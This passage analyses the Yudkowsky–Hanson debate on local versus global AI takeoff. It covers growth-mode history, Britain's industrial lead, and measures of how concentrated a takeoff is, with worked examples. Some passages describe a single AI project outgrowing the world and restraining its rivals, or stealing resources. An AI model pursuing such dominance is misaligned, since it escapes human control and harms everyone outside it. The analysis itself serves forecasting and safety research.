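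The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the quality of a mind can matter more than the number of minds. But it doesn't show how quickly a project could raise that quality, and it is a single case whose interpretation is disputed. Hanson interprets the research on human origins to mean that language and cultural learning came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clear difference in architecture. He told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

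During the debate, Yudkowsky estimated that superhuman AI needed about ten more insights, of which perhaps only one or two were important. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that progress since then has looked more like Hanson's picture, and cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter disagreed, saying that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with much more computing power, and that someone would soon match it with very simple code and at most a couple of new ideas. People can read the same history as a hundred small steps or as one large idea scaled up, so it doesn't settle the matter. Hanson acknowledged in *Foom Update* that the new systems suggest architecture has "a substantial influence", though not obviously more than in most earlier AI.

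### Computing power and the small project

The record is clearer on computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, and maybe on one from 1996. He still thought more hardware could help. *Hard Takeoff* points out that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He argued that even if ten thousand times the computing power made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, that might be enough to move it from improvements that eventually stop to improvements that keep producing more. But he saw the extra hardware as a bonus that a clever program might gain, and expected algorithms to matter more.

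According to the retrospective, the computing power used in developers' largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, growing more than ten-thousandfold. OpenAI estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a particular image-recognition result by a factor of 44 over the same years, though one commenter thought this estimate was far too generous. The retrospective counts this prediction in Hanson's favor. Yudkowsky told Ngo that many of the interesting results had come from people spending heavily on computing, to a degree that wasn't true in 2008. He attributed this to the researchers' limitations, not to a basic fact about computer science.

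This counts heavily against what the retrospective calls "a brain in a box in a basement", the tiny project that overtakes the world with one good idea. But it also makes it harder for followers to keep up with a rich leader, because they can quickly learn an algorithm from a paper but have to buy, house and power their own chips. The evidence against Yudkowsky's version of a local takeoff therefore partly supports another version, in which the project that pulls ahead starts with a large share of the world's computing power.

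### How much each improvement yields

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more capable an AI becomes when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. He sketches three cases in terms borrowed from nuclear reactors.

In the first case, returns diminish so fast that self-improvement stalls. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains the natural logarithm of that, about 6.908 units. If it adds this gain to its work in the next round, it puts in 1,006.908 units and gains about 6.915, and later gains are barely larger. In the second case, returns are just high enough to sustain steady compound growth, as in the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed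 it. In the third case, an AI can reinvest its gains quickly and at high returns, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories, and its intelligence explodes.

High returns don't by themselves make growth local. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge doesn't get further and further ahead. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Our hominid ancestors, by contrast, did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements made it into the chimpanzee gene pool.

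He then described two extreme takeoffs. In the extremely local one, there are few projects, their designs are incompatible, and the leaders don't publish. One project finds a basic algorithmic improvement that makes its AI's progress self-sustaining, and the AI can use more and more hardware while remaining a single coherent system. Its abilities rise so steeply towards the end that a seven-day lead puts it far ahead of its competitors, and it can shut them down or restrain them.

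The extremely global takeoff resembles the collective foom that he had attributed to Hanson in 2008, except that the AIs now have similar designs. Each AI earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as Stephen King does better by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it. Large AIs lack the internal bandwidth to act as one, so they split into parts with their own goals. Laggards catch up by acquiring knowledge cheaply, and nobody gets far ahead.

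A real takeoff could mix features of local and global scenarios, but Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently huge returns would produce a local foom regardless of the other features. He gave an example that he found too extreme to believe, in which a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds later. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, when keeping it secret that long would give them the universe. The one exception he mentioned was that very large minds might inevitably break up into quarrelling parts.

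This argument seems sound, though limited. However fast knowledge spreads, some rate of improvement would exceed it, which is also why Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between projects. But returns then have to be high relative to the speed of copying. If a project needs a year to exploit a discovery and its rivals need six months to copy it, the takeoff may be extraordinarily fast by ordinary standards and still fairly global. The five-second example also assumes that the discoverer needs nothing from outside. Any step that has to wait for new chips or physical experiments gives rivals time to catch up.

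There is little direct evidence about returns. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level within days without studying any human games. He took this as a sign that a good architecture can easily surpass centuries of accumulated human skill. Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress on their own. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that DeepMind's StarCraft II player did need human games to get started. Language models also learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Go provides unlimited practice with a definite winner every time, which few jobs do. One commenter argued that because AlphaGo Zero improved very fast without redesigning itself, a sudden rise might not require recursive self-improvement.

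In *Foom Update*, Hanson gave two reasons why recent AI hadn't made foom seem more likely to him. The new systems did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He regarded both as weak evidence, because he thought advanced AI was still a long way off. The first reason was a fair description of AI in 2022 but is now out of date, because AI firms use their models in their own research.

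### What the local case still rests on

The retrospective states each of the seven predictions as Yudkowsky's side would put it. It classes five as fairly easy to score and two as harder.

| Prediction | Scored for | Bearing on locality |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Slight |
| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | Slight, though Hanson's preferred future was an economy of emulations |
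| AIs can't easily exchange learned content | Hanson | Direct, since gains that spread don't stay local |
| One project's improvements won't help another much | Hanson | Direct, for the same reason |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Bad for tiny projects, perhaps good for rich ones |
| Human content matters little beside the right architecture | Neither | A project that needs other people's content is less self-sufficient |
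| Simple architectures generalise very well | Neither, since Yudkowsky may not have predicted it | One system could do the whole job of improving AI |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though a reader who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Hanson's lead is probably larger on locality alone, because Yudkowsky's two wins have little to do with that question.

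Yet Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on these premises. In 2013 he wrote that he leaned towards a local takeoff mostly because he expected very large returns, and less because AI designs were so diverse and incompatible. The argument from incompatible designs has fared worst, so he has lost a second, independent reason for his view. In 2008, someone who doubted that returns would be enormous could still expect a local takeoff because improvements had no way to spread. That person would now have to argue that a project can keep its secrets or has computing power its rivals can't match.

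Hanson's conclusion doesn't depend on every one of his premises either. He can accept that AIs are general and still expect them to improve in small steps, with rivals close behind. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) he listed three things he considers quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one in ten chance. If they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand times. A commenter on the essay objected that the first two are probably correlated, because an AI that could improve itself would be likely to advance quickly. If a lumpy advance had an even chance of also being a broad one, the combination would be five times as likely, at one in two hundred.

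Yudkowsky also suggested that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it. He thought that even if open-source projects would otherwise lead to a global takeoff, people who wanted a single well-designed AI to come first might be able to put one project far ahead of the rest by giving it enough money, computing power and good researchers.

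## Earlier growth transitions as evidence

In two blog posts on 19 and 20 June 2008, five months before the exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson also used history to argue for a global takeoff. Growth had suddenly become much faster on a few earlier occasions, and he asked how far those who went first had pulled ahead of everyone else.

The second post, *Outside View of Singularity*, takes its title from a distinction by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. People who take the inside view forecast from the details of the case at hand, while those who take the outside view forecast from how similar cases turned out. Hanson thought that almost everyone who wrote about a future "singularity", his word for a jump to much faster growth, took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors about details accumulate.

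### The growth modes

Hanson counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each began what he calls a growth mode, a long period in which something doubles at a fairly steady rate. He gave most of the figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article published the same month.

| Growth mode | Began | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
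|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | Brain size | About 37 million years | – |
| Humans (hunting) | 2 million years ago | Population | About 250,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | Farming population, world output | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | World output | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The hunting figure assumes that 10,000 protohumans became 4 million people over two million years, so their number doubled about nine times, or once every quarter of a million years. Hanson gave no doubling time for brains, but he wrote that they doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, which implies the table's doubling time of 37 million years and 150-fold speed-up. He called this oldest part of the series very speculative.

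If the next jump resembled the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double every week to every month. Dividing the current doubling time of fifteen years by those factors instead gives three weeks to three months, which would still be a very fast takeoff.

These figures are totals, so they don't show who gained. A new way of living can take over the world without any one actor doing so. Farmers, for example, soon outnumbered hunters, but people in several parts of the world took up farming independently, and no single group of farmers outgrew all the others.

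Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) contains a hint about who gains from a growth transition. It fits two million years of estimated world output with a formula that includes how easily one mode of growth can replace another. In the best fit, farming replaced hunting, whereas industry and farming complemented each other, which made the industrial transition smoother. A farmer who clears a forest has little use for the hunters who lived there, but a factory owner needs someone to grow food and cotton, so some of the gains from industry can go to people who are still farming.

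### Why going first may have come to matter less

In his 19 June post, Hanson argued that the first to adopt a new growth mode gain an advantage, but this advantage seemed to have shrunk with each transition. The next day he suggested three reasons for the decline.

One reason is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. Suppose the first movers stay ahead for about one doubling time, and that a human generation is 25 years. Early humans had 10,000 generations in which to out-breed their rivals, the first farmers had 36, and the first industrialists had less than one. Hanson admitted that this reason was sensitive to changes in generation times, which AI could change a great deal. If the economy doubled every month and an AI developer released an improved system every day, about thirty generations of AI would fit into each doubling, nearly as many as the first farmers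 had.

Hanson thought his other two reasons rested on more robust trends. One was the sharing of insights. Others who can learn an insight can use it themselves and survive, whereas an insight they can't learn spreads mainly when the descendants of those who have it displace everyone else. The shared standards in his later list of factors make such learning easier. His last reason was interdependence. Competitors who trade with one another are harder to displace, and trade has connected larger and larger groups over time. He gave the example of Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders.

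He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality between competing groups, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". But he expected a great deal of inequality in how often different people's minds were copied. In the IEEE Spectrum article, investors pay to scan a few unusually productive people and copy the resulting ems in huge numbers. He foresaw "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects", with perhaps trillions of copies of each of a few minds. Such an economy would be extremely concentrated if we counted the original minds, though many competing investors might own the copies.

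### Yudkowsky's two takeovers

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same history. When Hanson offered Engelbart's team as a test of whether a small group could outgrow the world, Yudkowsky asked how it differed from the two successful world takeovers, and specified that he did not mean farming or industry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* (19 November 2008) treats the origin of life as the first takeover. It describes a universe where, for billions of years, nothing built on earlier success. A star that burned for longer did not make the next star burn for longer. Then a molecule, or a cycle of molecules, began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made better copiers, which made more copies in turn. There was no other lineage to share improvements with or sell them to. Every living thing today descends from that first replicator.

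Yudkowsky thought life had won completely, in the sense that it would determine what happens to the rest of the universe, even though it makes up a negligible share of matter. As he pointed out, a single mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed every copy of the first replicator, and the Earth's crust still far outweighs all living things.

Yudkowsky's second example of a takeover is the human brain. *Surprised by Brains* is an imaginary argument between a believer and a sceptic who have watched the universe up to the arrival of the first humans. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to keep up because they share 95% of their genes with humans, and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. He also cites the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that you can benefit from trading even with someone who is worse than you at everything. The believer replies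 that the principle doesn't help chimpanzees, because explaining an idea to one takes more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth.

Hanson accepted both cases. He explained the human one by the barrier between gene pools, which Yudkowsky also cited in 2013. *Emulations Go Foom* attributes the vast leads of life over nonlife and of humans over other animals mainly to how hard it was for information to leak. Among humans, by contrast, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the lead of whoever had them first. So Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the past, and the open question was whether AI would face a barrier like the one between species.

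Both of Yudkowsky's cases involve many competing individuals rather than a single actor such as a project or a firm. The early humans who pulled away from the chimpanzees were a population of thousands who competed with one another, and the descendants of the first replicator have preyed on one another for billions of years. These cases are good evidence that one lineage can leave all others behind, but weaker evidence that a single agent with a plan can do so, unless copies of an AI would cooperate far better than members of a species do.

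### Extending a trend past its causes

Yudkowsky also objected to the method. In *The Weak Inside View* he accepted that the outside view works well for problems with similar causes, such as how late a building project will finish, but he thought it failed when the causes changed. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, depends on human engineers who think at a certain speed. Someone who extends the trend to 2015 may well be right, but extending it to a time when superintelligent machines design the chips assumes that the engineers' speed doesn't matter.

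Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Hanson's growth modes. He thought it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next big innovation was a series of drugs that each added five points to a person's IQ or an AI that could rewrite itself completely. Hanson replied that he had not done so. His estimate covered whatever innovation came next, and he accepted that different innovations might produce different rates.

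Hanson also used history to argue against Yudkowsky. If changes to the process of innovation matter most, as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, then growth should have sped up far more with the first humans than with farming or industry. Yet Hanson judged the three speed-ups to be of similar size. Yudkowsky doubted that growth in numbers was the right thing to measure. A new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting but use 10% more energy. It could replace every older wolf and still leave fewer wolves in total, because the amount of prey hasn't changed. A history of total numbers would therefore miss an extremely local event, in which one lineage displaced all the others.

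The objection to extending trends is stronger against Hanson's growth rates than against his claim about first movers. His only reason for expecting the next speed-up to be between 60 and 250 times was that the last two were. But he argued that gaps had narrowed because people became better at copying and more dependent on trade. That reasoning still applies only if rivals can copy AI. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* thought they might not be able to, since anyone can inspect a plough or a steam engine, but a firm can keep its AI's code on a server.

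### Britain's share of the world

Hanson gave no figures for Britain, but economic historians have estimated them. Their estimates for the eighteenth century are rough, especially for China and India.

Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain produced about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 23% in 1880. If its share had kept growing at that rate, it would have passed half around 1920. Instead it peaked at less than a quarter and fell to about 14% by 1913, because other countries industrialised too.

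Britain's peak share of total output, which also includes farming and services, was much lower. Angus Maddison's estimates put it at about 5% of world output in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913. Britain's share of a few industries was much higher. Around 1860, the country produced about half of the world's coal and slightly more than half of its iron, according to Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

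| What is counted | Britain's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 2.5% | 1870 |
| Total output | About 9% | 1870 |
| Manufacturing | About 23% | 1880 |
| Coal | About 50% | Around 1860 |
| Iron | About 53% | Around 1860 |

Britain had outgrown the rest of the world in iron production, while its economy as a whole had become large for its population. Iron and coal were the most important inputs to the new growth mode, much as computing power is for AI, so a leader's share of the crucial input may greatly exceed its share of the world economy.

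Whether Hanson is right that Britain gained little on its neighbours also depends on which quantity is measured. By Maddison's estimates, output per person in Britain was about 50% higher than in France in 1820 and about 70% higher in 1870, a modest change over half a century of industrialisation. For manufacturing output per person, however, Bairoch puts Britain only slightly ahead of the German states in 1750 but at more than four times their level in 1860.

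The followers then caught up over decades. In 1860 the German states manufactured about as much per person as Britain had in 1800, so Britain led by about sixty years. By 1913 Germany had reached about Britain's 1880 level, and the lead had shrunk to little more than thirty years. The United States had overtaken Britain in total manufacturing by 1900 and in manufacturing per person by 1913.

This fits Hanson's account of leaks quite well. Parliament tried to protect Britain's advantage by barring skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843, but workers left anyway and foreigners copied the machines. Still, a lead of thirty to sixty years was long even by the standards of industrial growth. World output was doubling about every 33 years between 1870 and 1913, so Germany in 1913 was about one doubling time behind. If a follower were again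 one doubling time behind in an economy that doubled every month, it would trail by only a month but have half as much of whatever was doubling, whether ability or output.

Measured by share of world manufacturing, Europe as a whole did outgrow the rest of the world, although no single European country did. Bairoch estimates that Europe, including Britain and Russia, had about 23% of world manufacturing in 1750 and 62% in 1900, while China's share fell from about a third to 6%. This agrees with Hanson's remark that the unit of the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe, but it makes the precedent much less reassuring for anyone outside the leading group.

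In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson allowed that even in a global takeoff, a leading nation in brain emulation might dominate the world as much as Britain once had. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, replied that a government with millions of loyal copies of its best people could go much further than Britain or any other historical empire.

### How much a few cases can support

The oldest data are so poor that they fit several accounts of growth. *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's 2000 paper as the main attempt its author knows of to examine whether a still faster growth mode is possible. Other economists, notably Michael Kremer in 1993, have instead treated the whole record until the mid-twentieth century as a single accelerating process, in which larger populations produce more ideas, and those ideas support larger populations. If Kremer is right,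 there may have been no separate transitions to compare. A contributor to the discussion in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the same history, wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

Kremer's work supports part of Hanson's argument about first movers. He compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the regions that had started with more land and people had more advanced technology, and tiny isolated populations had fallen furthest behind. So large gaps opened up between human societies when ideas could not travel between them. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on whether farming, industry and the first animal brains were the same kind of transition.

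The list gives much weaker support to the claim that gaps are shrinking. If the four advantages were unrelated, they would still fall in descending order one time in 24. That would be mild evidence of a trend if someone had measured them, but Hanson judged their sizes informally, and the posts and the article barely discuss who gained from the first animal brains. Without that case, the odds are one in six. Hanson also chose the cases because growth sped up, which tells us little about whether innovations spread similarly in each. Yudkowsky thought that using the one word "singularity" for all of them and for AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

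Hanson replied that every forecast compares new things with old ones. This is a fair defence of using history at all, but it doesn't show how far to trust this particular comparison. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight historical trends deserve in forecasts, or whether to prefer the long-run acceleration or the recent slowdown. Hanson was less confident than his conclusion about basement AIs might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

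## How to measure the concentration of a takeoff

The measured concentration of an AI takeoff can depend on whether we compare output, computing power or research effort. Nineteenth-century Britain, for example, outgrew the rest of the world in iron production but not in total output. The result can also depend on how we compare one actor's amount with everyone else's, because the usual methods can give different results from the same figures.

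### Four ways to compare the same actors

The simplest measure is the leader's share, *s*, which is the leader's amount divided by the world total. It doesn't show how large each rival is. A firm with 10% of the world's computing power may have nine equals, or it may be ten times the size of any rival.

The ratio of the leader's amount to the second actor's distinguishes these two cases. It suits a race between a few close competitors, but it doesn't measure their share of the world total. A firm can be ten times the size of its nearest rival while both hold a negligible share.

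The Herfindahl index takes every actor into account. The US Department of Justice, which uses it to review mergers, defines it as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. With shares in percent, the index is close to zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. The Department considers a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so a firm with 30% adds 900 and a firm with 3% adds 9.

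Finally, we can divide the leader's amount by everyone else's combined amount. The leader has outgrown the rest of the world when this ratio passes 1, which is when its share of the total passes one half. The table applies all four measures to some invented worlds.

| World | Leader's share | Leader ÷ second | Herfindahl index | Leader ÷ everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal actors | 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
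| One actor with 10%, ninety with 1% each | 10% | 10 | 190 | 0.11 |
| Two equal actors | 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| One actor with 70%, thirty with 1% each | 70% | 70 | 4,930 | 2.33 |

The Herfindahl index is almost the same in the last two worlds, although in one nobody is ahead and in the other a single actor has more than twice as much as the rest combined. The index measures how few actors hold most of the total, not whether one of them is far ahead. A market split equally among five firms would score 2,000, enough to count as highly concentrated.

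The index also depends heavily on the unit. In the earlier example, five firms in one country produce 180 units each, and five firms in the other produce 20 each. The index is 1,640 if we count firms and 8,200 if we count countries.

For locality, the comparison with everyone else combined is usually the most useful of the four, because it directly shows whether one actor has outgrown the world. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses thresholds of 50% and 99% of world output. If an actor has 51%, the rest of the world is almost as large, and one bad year could push the actor below half. An actor with 99% produces 99 times as much as everyone else together. However, the ratio doesn't distinguish between a rest of the world that is a close alliance and one made up of two hundred countries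 that can't cooperate.

### How a leader's share grows

A simple rule connects an actor's share to growth rates. Let *L* be the leader's output and *R* the output of everyone else combined. Then *s* = *L*/(*L* + *R*) and 1 − *s* = *R*/(*L* + *R*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the leader's share:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *L*/*R*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = ln *L* − ln *R*.

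The growth rate of any quantity is the rate at which its logarithm rises. So if the leader grows at rate *g* and the rest at rate *h*, the log odds of the leader's share rise at rate *g* − *h*. This holds even when the growth rates change. If they are constant, the log odds rise in a straight line.

Suppose an actor with 0.1% of world output doubles its output every month while the rest of the world doubles once a year. The log odds of its share start at ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.91, and reach zero when it has half of world output. The actor's growth rate is ln 2, or about 0.693 a month, and the rest of the world's is about 0.058, so the log odds rise by about 0.635 a month. Dividing 6.91 by 0.635 gives 10.9, so the actor passes half of world output after about eleven months and 99% after about eighteen.

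If the rest of the world doubles every two months instead, its growth rate is 0.347 a month, and the difference between the leader's rate and its own is also 0.347. The leader grows as fast as before but now needs twenty months to pass one half and thirty-three to pass 99%.

| Months | Leader's share, rest doubles yearly | World output, start = 1 | Leader's share, rest doubles every two months | World output, start = 1 |
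|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 6 | 4% | 1.5 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 12 | 67% | 6 | 6% | 68 |
| 18 | 99% | 265 | 34% | 774 |
| 24 | 99.98% | about 16,800 | 80% | about 20,900 |

After a year, world output has grown about eleven times as much in the second case as in the first, but the leader's share is 6% instead of 67%. Faster growth in the rest of the world made the takeoff faster and less local. If the rest of the world had also doubled its output every month, the takeoff would have been the fastest of the three, and the leader's share would have stayed at 0.1%.

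A takeoff stays just as local if everyone's growth slows by the same factor. If the leader doubles every year and the rest double every twelve years, the shares follow the same path as in the first case but take twelve times as long, so the leader's share passes one half in about eleven years.

Epidemiologists use this rule to track new variants of a virus. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains that the log odds of a new variant's frequency rise in a straight line, with a slope equal to the variant's growth rate minus that of the older strains. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, which describes a tool for estimating these slopes, gives the example of a variant with an advantage of 0.1 a day, whose frequency rises from 10% to 90% in 44 days.

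An economist could do the same with a firm's share of computing power or revenue. The slope gives the firm's growth advantage even if estimates of the world total are rough. If the line flattens out, the other firms are now growing almost as fast. They may have copied the firm's improvements or raised more money, and the slope alone doesn't show which.

The rest of the world contains many actors, though, and its growth rate rises as the fastest-growing ones come to make up more of it. Suppose the leader in the first case has a rival half its size that also doubles every month, while everyone else still doubles yearly. The leader passes one half after twelve months, only a month later than before, but it never reaches 99%. Its share levels off at two thirds, because the rival is soon the only other actor of significant size. If the rival had started as big as the leader, neither would ever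 have reached one half. The ratio of leader to second is therefore worth knowing even when the second actor is tiny.

It's also easy to forget that the rest of the world is growing. Forethought considers whether one firm could come to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. In its example, the firm starts with $1 trillion of capital, which doubles every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. That is more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world had at the start. But if everyone else's capital doubled yearly, they would have about $670 trillion by then, and the firm would have only 43% of the total. It would pass half about two weeks later. Forethought thinks capital is unlikely to double monthly right after AGI arrives, though it later revised the article to say that very fast doubling was more plausible after a burst of progress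 in AI software.

If growth is exponential, one half is only a convenient marker. But in Forethought's simplest model of growth after AGI, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that *g* = *kL* for some constant *k*. If the rest of the world trades so freely that it acts as one economy, then *h* = *kR*, and the leader's log odds change at the rate *k*(*L* − *R*). They rise if the leader has more than half of world output and fall if it has less, so even a small difference from one half grows over time. The model leaves out copying, and Forethought considers this omission the strongest objection to it.

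### Capability has no natural share

It is meaningless to say that one laboratory has 40% of the world's capability, because abilities, unlike dollars, chips or tonnes of iron, do not add up to a total across firms. If two AI systems each answer 80% of the questions in an exam correctly, they may get the same questions right, in which case the two together still answer only 80%. Similarly, two chess players rated 1,500 do not play like one player rated 3,000 when they play together.

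We could measure the work each system does or the money it earns, but both are forms of output. They also depend on how many copies of the system are running and what its owner charges. To compare capability itself, we need a measure that doesn't require adding abilities together.

Lead time is the most common one. It requires only that we can tell when one system has reached the level of another. To turn it into a gap in size, we need some scale on which doubling makes sense, such as the amount of useful work a system does in a day. If both actors double at the same steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

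2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

The earlier figures for a rival six months behind come from this formula. If the doubling time falls fast enough, the lead in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows very large.

When growth rates differ, lead time also depends on whether we measure it backwards or forwards. Suppose the leader is now twice as capable as its rival and doubles its capability every month, while the rival doubles every year. The leader was at the rival's present level one month ago, so the rival seems to be one month behind, but it will need a year to reach the leader's present level. "Lead time" here means the forward-looking figure, which is the one that matters for locality, but nobody can observe it until the rival reaches that level. Estimates based on past release dates give the backward-looking figure, so they will understate the lead of an actor that has just sped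 up.

Another measure is the number of tasks on which an actor is better than everyone else. It requires only a ranking for each task, but it ignores the size of each lead and the importance of each task. A laboratory that is barely the best at 90 tasks out of 100 has only a slight lead, yet it would score far higher than one that is mediocre at most things but far ahead at AI research, which might be about to pull ahead of everyone. The list of tasks is also arbitrary. If we replace "programming" with a separate task for each of fifty programming languages, whoever is best at programming may seem to be best at almost everything.

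Hanson uses a more demanding test in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. For Hanson's "local explosion" to happen, the small project's AI has to become more effective than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources, at innovating, or at some combination of the two. By innovating, Hanson means making the AI better at a wide range of mental tasks for given resources. The rest of the world includes all the other AIs, and it is also innovating and protecting itself from theft.

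This test compares results, which avoids the problem of adding up abilities. We can roughly total what everyone else steals or discovers, even if we can't total how clever they are. The test also measures what an actor does now rather than what it has accumulated, so a small actor could pass it long before it had a large share of anything.

Out-innovating everyone else combined is harder than growing faster than they do. The actor with 0.1% of world output that doubles every month is gaining on the rest from the first day. But in its first month it adds only 0.1% of the original world output, while the rest of the world, doubling yearly, adds about 6%. If we take added output as a crude measure of innovation, the actor out-innovates everyone else once *gL* is greater than *hR*. Since it grows twelve times as fast as the rest, this happens when it is a twelfth of their size. It reaches that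 size after about seven months, with less than 8% of world output. An observer who applied Hanson's test would be warned four months earlier than one who waited for the actor to pass half of world output.

The test's main limitation is that an actor either passes or fails. A laboratory responsible for 40% of the world's innovation would fail, although almost anyone would call that takeoff quite local. One actor's share of all innovation would be a better measure, if there were a unit for counting innovations. Theft and innovation are also hard to combine. An AI might be extremely good at breaking into other people's computers but contribute nothing to AI research, and Hanson doesn't say how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

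### Who has the computing power

Computing power is easier to add up than capability, but a single chip can have an owner, a user who rents it, and a third party who could take it from both. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, presents how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it as three separate questions in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models.

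Shares of computing power differ greatly depending on whether they are counted by owner or by user. Five technology companies that run huge data centres owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used roughly 20% to 30%. An owner that develops AI may also use only part of what it owns. Google, for example, divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other internal work and its cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. Crediting all of these chips to the laboratory overstates its share, and counting the rented ones again under the customers' names brings the world total to more than 100%.

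Control of chips is different from both ownership and use. A laboratory with a ten-year contract controls its rented chips fairly securely, whereas one that rents by the month could lose them to a higher bidder. A government that owns no chips may still be able to seize a data centre or forbid its owner to serve foreign customers. Use is the better measure of who can train the best model this year, but control matters more if the takeoff lasts long enough for chip owners and governments to react.

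The world total is uncertain too, because chips take months to install after they ship. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the computing power in operation at the end of 2025 equaled about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. A laboratory using the equivalent of 3 million would have 19% of the first total and 25% of the second.

Research effort is harder to measure than computing power. We can count researchers, their salaries or the computing power they use for experiments, but these measures can differ, since a firm with few researchers may run a large share of the experiments. Once AIs do most of the research, the number of human researchers will be a very poor measure of research effort. Forethought instead refers to "quality-adjusted cognitive labour", which counts the mental work of people and AIs together and gives more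 weight to better work. By this measure, a firm with sole access to the most advanced AI might control nearly 100% of the world's mental work. It could still own only a tiny part of the world's factories, so Forethought treats acquiring physical capital as a separate step that the firm might fail.

### Revenue, value added and a firm with opposite results

World output counts each firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for the goods and services it uses up. Suppose an AI firm sells $100 billion of services and pays a cloud company $60 billion for computing, and the cloud company pays a power company $10 billion for electricity. The three firms' revenues add up to $170 billion, but the AI firm's customers have bought only $100 billion of services. The AI firm's value added is $40 billion, so dividing its revenue by world output would make its share look two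 and a half times as large as it is.

The essay *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* notes that computing costs will consume some of AI firms' rapidly growing revenue, and that Anthropic's costs were reportedly much lower than OpenAI's. Two firms with the same revenue can therefore have quite different value added.

Value added can also change without any change in the AI. If the firm in the example bought its own data centres instead of renting them, its value added would rise sharply, because statisticians treat buying chips as an investment and renting them as a running cost. The firm would look more dominant even though its AI was no better and its customers paid the same as before.

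Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a firm called Halden rents most of the world's AI chips. It has $300 billion in revenue and pays other firms $220 billion, mostly for computing.

| What we count | Halden | World total | Halden as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips used | 60 million | 100 million | 60% |
| AI chips owned | 5 million | 100 million | 5% |
| Revenue, compared with world output | $300 billion | $120 trillion | 0.25% |
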